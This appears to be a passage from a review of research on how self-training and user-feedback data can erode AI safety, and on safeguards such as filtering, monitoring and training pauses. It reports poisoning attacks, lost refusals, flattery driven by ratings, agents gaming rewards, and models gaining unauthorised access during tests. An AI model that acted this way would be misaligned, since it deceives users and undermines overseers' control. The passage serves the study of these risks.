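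The main experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters and simulated the voting. In one set, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. The researchers report that votes alone could teach the model about an imaginary animal, make it repeat false financial news and lead it to write insecure code, without noticeably affecting its general abilities. When the attacker could write training examples directly, the model chose the false fact in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open ones. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on what votes could do.

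No ordinary user supplies a tenth of the feedback on a popular chatbot. A few hundred votes among millions might still be enough if what matters is the number of planted examples and not their share of the data, as in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. But Souly's team mostly planted behaviours that needed a trigger, so the clean examples did not contradict them. Honest users would often vote against a false claim about a familiar subject. They would rarely vote against one about an imaginary animal, because hardly anyone would ask about it.

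## What happens to safety when models train on data they made or gathered?

An AI system can become less safe by learning from its own data even when nobody is trying to corrupt it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this in systems that change in four ways. Some retrain their language model on data it generated. Others keep the model's parameters fixed but build up a memory of past tasks, collect software tools, or revise their workflow, the series of steps they follow to complete a task. The researchers call such a change misevolution when it unintentionally makes the system's behaviour worse.

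In most of the tests, researchers gave a system harmful requests before and after it changed. The refusal rate is the share of these requests that the system declined. The safe rate is the share of its responses that an automatic judge did not count as harmful, so it also includes failed attempts to help with the request.

### Training on self-made tasks

Shao and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after Absolute Zero training, in which a model writes coding tasks and learns by solving them. All four started as base models, two general and two specialised in programming. In the table, the first three result columns are safe rates and the last is a refusal rate, all in percentages.

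| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen (refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| General 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell. Chance could explain some of the smaller drops on HarmBench, which has 400 requests, and HEx-PHI, which has 300, but not the drops on SALAD-Bench, which has over 21,000. The 7-billion-parameter coder model refused 50 of RedCode-Gen's 160 requests for malicious programs before training and only one afterwards, although the tasks it had practised contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers also trained the two smaller models again for 200 steps, testing them every ten, and the safe rate on HarmBench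 tended to fall as training went on.

Two other self-trained systems also became less safe. AgentGen is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on planning tasks that a model generated. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising increasingly difficult tasks that another model sets. The share of 140 test cases in which SEAgent completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training. Before training, it refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media, but afterwards it did so. Its results got much worse on cases involving phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, but improved on cases involving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. With only 140 cases across ten categories, the results for a single category are not very reliable.

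Absolute Zero reports a worrying output from its Llama model. While inventing a task, the model wrote that the aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The paper calls this an "uh-oh moment". The model was supposed to be writing a difficult puzzle, so it may just have been describing the puzzle melodramatically. The example would be more troubling if such remarks became more common during training, which a single passage cannot show.

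The safety scores are better evidence, but they do not show that self-made data caused the decline. All four Absolute Zero models started as base models, so they had no separate safety training to lose. Their refusals probably came from pretraining text in which people or chatbots refused things. The loss of some of those refusals is weak evidence of what would happen to a model whose developer had carefully trained it to refuse. AgentGen is more informative because it started from a version of Llama that Meta had trained to be safe.

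The safe rate can also fall because a model has become more capable. If a base model answers a request for a scam email with unrelated text, the judge counts the response as safe. After training, the same model might write the email, and its score would fall even though training had not made it less likely to refuse. Greater capability cannot easily explain the loss of refusals on RedCode-Gen, where the judge counted a response as a refusal only if the model clearly declined.

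Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals too. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in a 2024 conference paper that fine-tuning can make a safety-trained model less safe even when the people doing it intend no harm. Shao's team did not compare self-training with other kinds of training, so the decline they found may come from training on any narrow skill without safety examples.

A proper control would train two copies of one safety-trained model with the same algorithm and number of steps, one on tasks it had written and the other on tasks people had written. Researchers would then give both models harmful requests, along with harmless ones to check whether they had just become more capable or more obedient. A partial version would be easy to run with the two models in the Absolute Zero paper that trained on coding problems people had selected. If those models lost as many refusals as the models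 that wrote their own tasks, self-made data would not be the main cause.

Even then, self-training might be riskier in practice. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a fixed dataset can add examples of refusals before training starts. Shao and colleagues point out that developers have less control over data that a system generates as it goes along.

### Choosing between answers and collecting tools

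Changing a system's workflow can make it refuse less often, without any training. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for workflows that solve more coding problems. The search started with a one-step workflow in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote one answer. After 20 rounds, the researchers took the workflow that did best on ordinary coding problems. That workflow had the model write three answers and then combined them in a selection step. On the RedCode-Gen requests, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced working malicious code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

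The selection step tended to favour more detailed answers. In one case, it preferred a program that really communicated with an attacker's server to one that only printed a message pretending to. A preference like this would remove most refusals by itself. Suppose each of the three answers has an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the system refuses only if all three do. The chance of that is

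0.363³ ≈ 4.8%,

which is close to the 5.6% the researchers measured. The match may be partly luck, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. But it shows how trying several answers, which helps with mathematics, can also help a system get past its own refusals.

The tests of tools are harder to interpret. In one, researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking a compressed folder, and gave the agent a reason to write a reusable tool. The second was similar but risky. For example, the folder might contain a file that would overwrite part of the computer's system when unpacked. Agents handled an average of 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely across eight leading models, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o.

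Reusing a tool can cause harm. One agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which someone could use to identify the patients. But the researchers did not test agents that wrote new code for each task. Those agents might have made just as many mistakes, so the 65.5% figure does not show that collecting tools makes an agent less safe.

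In the other test, agents had to turn software from the internet into tools. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in eight popular projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. The best of six models rejected only 7.28% of the samples, and GPT-4o rejected one.

The agents' instructions made this failure more likely by telling the agent to package the whole project, rely mainly on its introductory file, and use the code only for reference. When the researchers asked for a safety check first, two of the models rejected nearly 70% of the samples. The models could often recognise malicious code but did not look for it unless asked. An agent that collects its own tools would need to check for malicious code every time, because anyone can publish software it might find.

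### Acting on past experience

Memory had some of the largest effects in Shao and colleagues' experiments. They built a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B, one of the largest open coding models at the time, and let it work for three rounds on 50 software problems. The agent saved the strategies that worked to its memory. They then gave it the 160 requests for malicious programs, with and without that memory. With memory, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining quarter of requests with memory, the agent neither refused nor wrote code that fully worked.

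Here the model clearly refused some requests in the first test, so its refusals could fall in the second. But besides the notes, the second prompt also told the agent to draw on earlier successes and use their strategies to complete the current task. The researchers did not test that instruction with harmless, unrelated notes, so the instruction may account for part of the effect.

They also tested whether agents would repeat actions that had earned good feedback, even against the interests of the people they served. They wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent read about three past successes and three past failures and then answered a new request. On average, seven leading models acted inappropriately 71.8% of the time with these memories and never without them. One customer-service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for. A medical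 agent told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers built the cases. They wrote the memories so that the wrong action had succeeded most often, and the customer-service agent's instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The experiment shows that leading models can follow a misleading score they are given, but not how often an agent's real experience would mislead it in this way.

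A second version of the test let an agent build its own memory through 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable until about the 60th conversation. Then, after receiving a high rating for an unjustified refund, it began giving refunds in many other cases. This example shows how one experience can change an agent suddenly, but it comes from a single simulation with ten test questions. Simulated feedback can also be unrealistic. In one set of instructions the researchers published, the simulated customer gave a high score only if the salesperson lied about the product.

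In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Absolute Zero team, tested agents whose memories came only from harmless tasks. The agents used simulated websites, such as shops and forums, or planned chores in a simulated home. The system saved short lessons from these tasks and showed the agent the three most relevant ones at the start of each new task. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, such as pouring water on an alarm clock and turning it on. They tested seven language models without changing their parameters.

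All seven models carried out more harmful tasks on all three tests after they received the lessons. The average rate rose from about 47% to 59% on a set of 100 browser tasks, from 49% to 52% on a larger set of web tasks, and from 22% to 30% on household tasks. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model on the browser tasks, rose from 17% to 23%.

Zhao and colleagues think this happens because the lessons describe how to complete tasks but never when to stop. They examined cases in which an agent had behaved safely without the lessons and unsafely with them. In many, the lesson described an action that is fine in most situations but dangerous in some, such as lighting a fire. In others, it gave a general procedure that worked just as well for a harmful task. In a smaller group, the agent had originally failed because its answer was in the wrong format, not because it refused, and the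 lessons fixed the format. This was the main cause in 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the home, so some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence.

Long prompts can make a model worse in general, so the researchers also ran a control in which they removed the lessons and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same amount. The table shows how often, in percent, each model carried out the harmful browser tasks in this experiment.

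| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone therefore explains little of the change. The control is imperfect, because the longer instructions added clarifications and constraints that might have made the agents more cautious. Two of the five models became slightly safer in the home with the longer instructions than they had been at the start. A better comparison would add lessons of the same length and format that describe no actions, to test the explanation about action, and lessons written by people about the same tasks, to show whether it matters that the agent gathered the lessons itself.

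Another experiment supports the explanation more directly. When the memory included examples of agents refusing harmful tasks, GPT-4o's unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the model also completed fewer harmless tasks. The agents seem to do more of whatever their memory shows, whether that is acting or refusing.

The effect may have a limit. In the longest run, an agent based on Qwen3-32B learned from more than 800 harmless tasks, and its rate of unsafe behaviour rose only from about 52% to 55%. Lessons stored in memory are also easier to undo than training, because deleting them leaves the original model unchanged. The behaviour would become harder to remove if a developer later trained a new model on records of the agent's work.

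### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Removing harmful content from those records before training may not be enough, because some traits can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025 and published their work in *Nature* in 2026. They told a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then removed any output that mentioned the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud's team also fine-tuned a teacher to behave badly in many situations, and a student trained on its number sequences picked up this behaviour.

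The effect usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model, or at least to behave very similarly. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and giving the teacher its trait changes them by a small amount Δ. Let J be a table of how much a small change in each parameter alters the model's output on the number task. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the square of this difference, a small step moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

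Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

Learning to produce the teacher's numbers can therefore pull the student towards the teacher's other traits, but cannot push it away from them. Cloud's team proved a more general result of this kind, as Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. The result does not show how strongly any particular trait will pass on. It also does not apply when the two models start with different parameters, because the same change to the parameters can then have quite different effects. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from an Olmo model that preferred cats, dogs or tigers, and the Qwen model did not pick up any of the three preferences.

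A model that trains only on its own output is both teacher and student, so it has no new trait to pass on. The danger comes when a developer trains a fresh copy of the base model on data from an earlier version. If the earlier version had a flaw, the new copy could pick it up from the data, even if the developer had discarded the earlier version.

Ordinary sentences can also pass a trait from one model to another. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal while it rewrote sentences about other subjects. They discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or mentioned the animal, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest. When the first copy was told to love dolphins, the second copy's preference for them rose by 19 percentage points. The increase was almost as large when the first copy had to faithfully rewrite sentences that insulted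 dolphins.

The strength of the effect varies a lot between traits. In the same study, the preference for eagles also rose clearly, but the preferences for elephants and wolves rose by less than 3 points each, and the result for owls could have been chance. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a preference for whales passed almost completely through written summaries, while one for giraffes did not pass at all. A student may also pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found with colour preferences.

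In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) think subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute because it trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. A higher rank means more extra parameters. In one experiment, a Qwen model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After it trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, this rose to 20.8% at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32, but only 22.0% at rank 256. When Nief and colleagues trained all the model's parameters instead, subliminal learning disappeared. They did not find it in Llama 3.1 at all.

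The effect also depended on the system prompt, the general instructions a model receives before a user's request. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves half the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time when tested without it.

If Nief and colleagues are right, a developer that trains all of a model's parameters may have little to worry about. But Cloud's team and Gisler's team both found the effect in models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI has not said which method that service uses. The experiments mostly tested harmless preferences in fairly small models.

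Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait would persist over several generations of models. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers that model generated. They used the copy's numbers to train another, and continued for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the first teacher always mentioned owls, the next model did so in 55.6% of its answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

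The preference faded because nothing in the process favoured it, unlike in bias amplification, where each model's filter makes a small preference grow. These results come from chains the researchers chose partly for their success. In another chain, the first teacher produced very few usable number sequences, and the trait died out.

The models could also have the trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls. But their activations, the internal signals a model computes as it processes text, were still shifted in the same direction as the original teacher's. When the researchers added the shift from one of these models to an untreated model, that model sometimes mentioned owls, even without the system prompt. A developer who tested only the tenth-generation models' answers without the system prompt would have concluded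 that the trait was gone.

### Two cases at OpenAI

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, but one well-known failure involved real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged them to act on anger or impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The following month, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery under control. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings can reward flattery. The update included several other changes, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separated their effects, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

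People at OpenAI had decided to use the ratings, so the system was not choosing its own data. But users were rating the model's own answers, which made this a milder, real-life version of what happened in Williams and colleagues' simulations. OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial had both gone well before the release. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Flattery is easy to notice once millions of people are talking to a model. Users would have been much less likely to notice a small political bias or a tendency to write insecure code.

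Problems can also appear during training itself. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent reached an outside service without permission.

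## Can people supervise what a self-training system learns?

Stopping a training run helps only if someone notices the problem, and a slow change in what a model learns may go unnoticed. So developers also need safeguards for the training data itself. The simplest is to keep mixing in text that people wrote.

### Keeping human data in the mix

In the earlier example, where a filter keeps 55% of one kind of text and 45% of another, the favoured kind settles at about 55% instead of rising towards 100% if half of each round's data is fresh and evenly split. If x is the favoured kind's share in one round, its share in the next is

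x′ = ½ × ½ + ½ × 0.55x / (0.45 + 0.1x).

The first term is the fresh data and the second is the filtered output. When x is 55%, filtering raises the share in the model's output to about 60%. Averaging that with the fresh data's 50% brings it back to 55%, so the bias stops growing but doesn't go away.

If developers collect the fresh half from the web, however, some of it will be text that people generated with the current model and posted. The table shows the level at which the favoured kind settles if part of the supposedly fresh text is the model's own output.

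| Share of "fresh" text written by the model | Where the favoured kind settles |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Half | 59% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% |
| All | rises towards 100% |

In the last row, the fresh half always has the same mix as the previous round, so it slows the drift but never reverses it. Human writers can cause a milder form of this problem if they pick up the model's preferences. If 60% of people's own text were of the favoured kind, the share would settle at about 64%.

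A developer could avoid contamination by training on text archived before chatbots were common. But the archive would go out of date, and a system meant to go beyond human knowledge would learn less and less from it. Human data also offers little protection against a planted backdoor, since extra clean text hardly weakened the attack in the 250-document study.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also remove material from the training data that they don't want a model to learn. This safeguard relies on training data limiting which facts a model can learn, so leaving out dangerous facts should keep the model from learning them.

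O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 specialist papers, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. The stricter filter removed every document the search found, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The milder filter used a small classifier to review some of these documents and put back the ones it judged harmless. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters.

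A model can score 46% on the usual multiple-choice test of this knowledge by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in another version of the test they hid the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

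The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the specialist text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a topic, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid that training.

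The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, and answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage.

A year later, O'Brien (2026) worried in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the paper had been too optimistic. It had assumed that a model with a search tool would add little for an attacker who could search without it. O'Brien now thinks this assumption relied too much on the chatbots of 2025, because the agents of 2026 speed up even skilled people. A commenter there objected that a capable enough model could work out the missing knowledge from general physics and chemistry. If so, filtering will be better at keeping rare facts from a model than at limiting its skills or discoveries.

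In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot said it had removed data related to cyberattacks from the training text and practice tasks for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model while keeping general programming skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody has independently verified the figures. Much of the skill probably survived because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming.

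Filtering is even harder when a system gathers its own data. The system could go online, find the papers that developers had removed, and train on them, so developers would have to filter everything it collected as well as its original training text.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. A model can be rude without knowing any rare facts. Other researchers had filtered toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model has to recognise such behaviour to avoid it.

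In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves worse because its training data is full of stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

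The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with a choice between two actions. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can make the successor follow either the developers' goals or the system's own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these situations, with roughly 2,800 documents of each type per situation. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning, in percent.

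| Training data | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and the effect carried over to situations that the documents did not describe. All four models then went through the same fine-tuning. Afterwards, when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples still chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The gap between them had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25.

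The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Choosing at random would give the bad action 50% of the time, so the rates of 45% for the ordinary model and 51% for the model trained with added bad examples could partly reflect near-random choices. After fine-tuning, the model trained on bad examples did better than the ordinary one.

The method also takes fairly little training and only slightly reduces ability. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the good examples in a final stage of only a billion tokens. The fine-tuned models' average score on seven tests of ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

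But choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools. The models also weren't trained with reinforcement learning, which is how a self-training system would do most of its learning, so nobody knows whether the effect would persist after it. Good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving badly in general.

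Models wrote all of the roughly 15 million synthetic documents, far too many for people to check. Training on them could pass on hidden traits of the models that wrote them. But this kind of transfer, called subliminal learning, usually requires the teacher and student models to share a base model, and the documents came from several model families.

### A model that cleans its successor's data

If filtering training data once helps, filtering it repeatedly might help more. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes that developers train a model on a set of documents, have it score each one against written rules, and remove those that break the rules. They would then train a new model on the rest and repeat the process. Meta reportedly did one round of this when it used Llama 2 to filter data for Llama 3. Young reports no experiments and knows of no study that deliberately repeated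 the process.

The process must end, because it only removes documents and there are only so many to remove. At that point, the model approves of everything it trained on. If each round removes a share p of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after n rounds is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A filter that catches half of the remaining harmful text in each round would leave about 3% of the original amount after five rounds. This assumes the filter doesn't improve, but Young thinks it might, because a model that has read mostly clean text may find harmful text more unusual.

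The weakness is the assumption that every round can catch the same share of what remains. Suppose the model does not recognise 200 of 1,000 harmful documents as harmful. After five rounds, 25 of the other 800 remain, along with all 200 unrecognised ones, for a total of 225 rather than the 31 that the formula predicts. Each new model learns from those 200 documents, so there is no reason to expect it to filter them out any better than the last one did. A prejudice in the filter would grow with each round, as in the example of bias amplification.

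Young accepts that a model's approval of its own data does not make the data good. The final collection can only be as good as the written rules. Documents that are harmless separately may also be dangerous together, and removing the obviously dangerous documents could leave mostly these combinations.

Young also claims to prove a limit on how much useful material the process can lose, but the proof does not hold. Suppose a collection has 100 harmful documents and 1,000 useful ones, including 10 that are both. Removing only those 10 removes 10% of the harmful documents. Under Young's formula, the loss of useful documents should then be at most 0.1%, but it is actually 1%.

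A more convincing advantage is that people can read documents but not a model's parameters. If an auditor checks 3,000 documents at random and finds nothing harmful, they can be about 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the collection is harmful. Random checks can reveal widespread problems, but they are unlikely to find a small number of planted documents. If 250 of the Olmo team's 9.7 billion web pages were poisoned, a random sample of 100,000 would have only about a 0.3% chance of including even one.

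### Measuring drift between rounds

Young's method would also produce a record of how judgements change. If one model rates a document acceptable and its successor rejects it under the same rules, people can read the document and ask what changed.

Pope and colleagues planned to compare the models' writing instead, by sorting texts from an old and a new version into groups. They expected some problems with the sorting, which can group texts by quirks of phrasing or put praise and criticism of the same subject together. Eventually, they wanted a language model to check the differences against what the training was supposed to change and flag anything unexpected.

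Their other project was a set of tests of whether a model understands its own values and how they might change. A model would have to distinguish its present values from its future ones, predict how an event would affect them, and judge whether the effect was desirable. Developers could then stop a training run if the results got worse. But a model that can predict how training will change it could use that ability to resist the change, so a high score would not be purely reassuring.

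Researchers have since built tools for examining a model's internal activations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues recorded a model's activations while it displayed a trait, such as flattery, and while it displayed the opposite. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and movement in that direction during fine-tuning tends to predict how much of the trait the model will show afterwards. Researchers can also use the method to flag training examples likely to cause this shift before training on them. But they must name the trait in advance, whereas Pope and colleagues hoped to find changes that nobody had thought to look for.

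Test results can depend on who labels and chooses the tests. If a model has drifted towards treating slanted articles as neutral and also labels the test articles, it will label the slanted ones neutral and the test will show no drift. Even if the labels are correct, choosing among tests can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a system behaves safely 90% of the time and tries 20 sets of 50 questions. If it reports only its best result, there is about a 91% chance that the reported rate will be 96% or higher. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a training process that keeps whatever scores well will also select the best result.

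People can write the tests and keep them out of the training data, but they can only test for problems they have thought of. OpenAI, for example, had no test for flattery.

### Repairing a system that has changed

If a test reveals a problem, developers can try to repair the system. Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for each kind of misevolution they found. They gave a model a short round of safety training after its self-training. They told agents with memories to treat those memories as references and make their own decisions, and they added an instruction to pay attention to safety to the workflow's selection step. All figures in the table are percentages.

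| What had changed | Measure | Before the change | After the change | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, through self-training | Safe rate | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.75 |
| Memory | Refusal rate | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Workflow | Refusal rate | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

Safety training appears to have restored most of what the model had lost, but the improvement amounts to only 13 of the 400 requests in the test and could be partly luck. The instructions about memory and workflow recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Agents that had learned from misleading feedback still acted inappropriately in 51.4% of cases with the memory instruction, down from 71.8%.

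As described earlier, asking for a safety check worked better for agents that turned software from the internet into tools. Shao and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, scanning each new tool for flaws and having another model recheck it before every new use.

These experiments repaired a system once. A system that keeps training would need repairs after every round, and the study did not measure whether the repairs would keep up with the damage. Safety training could also hide a problem, as when Williams and colleagues' filtered model learned subtler manipulation.

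### Keeping people in the loop

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, think developers should aim for AI systems that do research together with human researchers, rather than systems that improve themselves without people. They call this approach co-improvement in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They want developers to create tests and training data for the skills it needs, from choosing problems and designing experiments to analysing mistakes, much as developers have already done for programming.

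Part of their case is about safety. A system told to "solve AI" might pursue that goal without considering human needs, and people who take part in every step have more chances to notice this and change direction. They contrast this with Silver and Sutton's agents, which would learn largely by themselves. Better systems might also help find their own flaws.

They also claim that co-improvement would be faster. Past advances in AI took researchers years of false starts, and people and AI systems are currently good at different things, so a team of both should find the next advance sooner than either alone. This is plausible while AI systems still need help with research. But the paper offers no data and does not discuss whether involving people could slow research.

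Human review will probably slow self-training by a larger factor as the systems improve. Suppose a round of training takes a machine 8 hours and people need another 16 to review it, so that review makes each round three times as long. If the machine becomes ten times faster and the people don't, each round takes 16.8 hours instead of 0.8, which is 21 times as long. A company that skipped review would then have a large advantage over one that didn't. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, and they expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to produce a system that can improve itself.

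Working closely with a system could also make people worse judges of it. Weston and Foerster want people and the system to influence each other, but in Wei and colleagues' model, people whose tastes move towards a system's output stop correcting it. Reviewers who had not worked with the system would be less affected.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some developers to supervise training data even if it slows them down. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to sort job applications. Developers must document where their data came from and how they prepared it, and check it for gaps and harmful biases. They must pay particular attention when a system's output can influence its later input, as in the filtering example.

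Article 15 sets further requirements for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk of biased output feeding back into the system, or reduce it as far as possible. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article sets no numerical limit on drift or poisoning. A developer that searched carefully could still miss a few hundred planted documents.

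These duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. Another law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Omnibus had entered into force.

The Act also lets a system keep learning without a new assessment if the developer described the changes in advance. This suits a fixed learning procedure better than a system that decides for itself what to learn. Articles 10 and 15 cover particular uses of AI rather than general-purpose models as such, and the Act mostly exempts research and testing before release. Developers therefore still largely decide whether to stop a risky training run inside a laboratory.

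### Pausing risky training

Anthropic made such a decision in the summer of 2026. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. The models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in another company's test setup had left them connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose.

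Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. An environment is the set of tasks, tools and scoring rules in which a model practises, so pausing one cuts off a source of training data. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review or better monitoring tools, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

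The pause shows that a leading developer can stop part of its training when it sees a reason to, but detecting the problem was harder. Anthropic later said that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by doing something it is not allowed to do. It is also trying to fix or remove environments that reward bad behaviour, but says that monitoring training and preventing models from gaming their rewards become harder as models advance.

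OpenAI also kept many training and testing jobs for its Astra models on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety work. It has expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work, which could reveal a bad plan before a model carries it out. This monitoring depends on the written reasoning matching what the model is doing. Training can weaken that match, and Pope and colleagues worry about this semantic drift.
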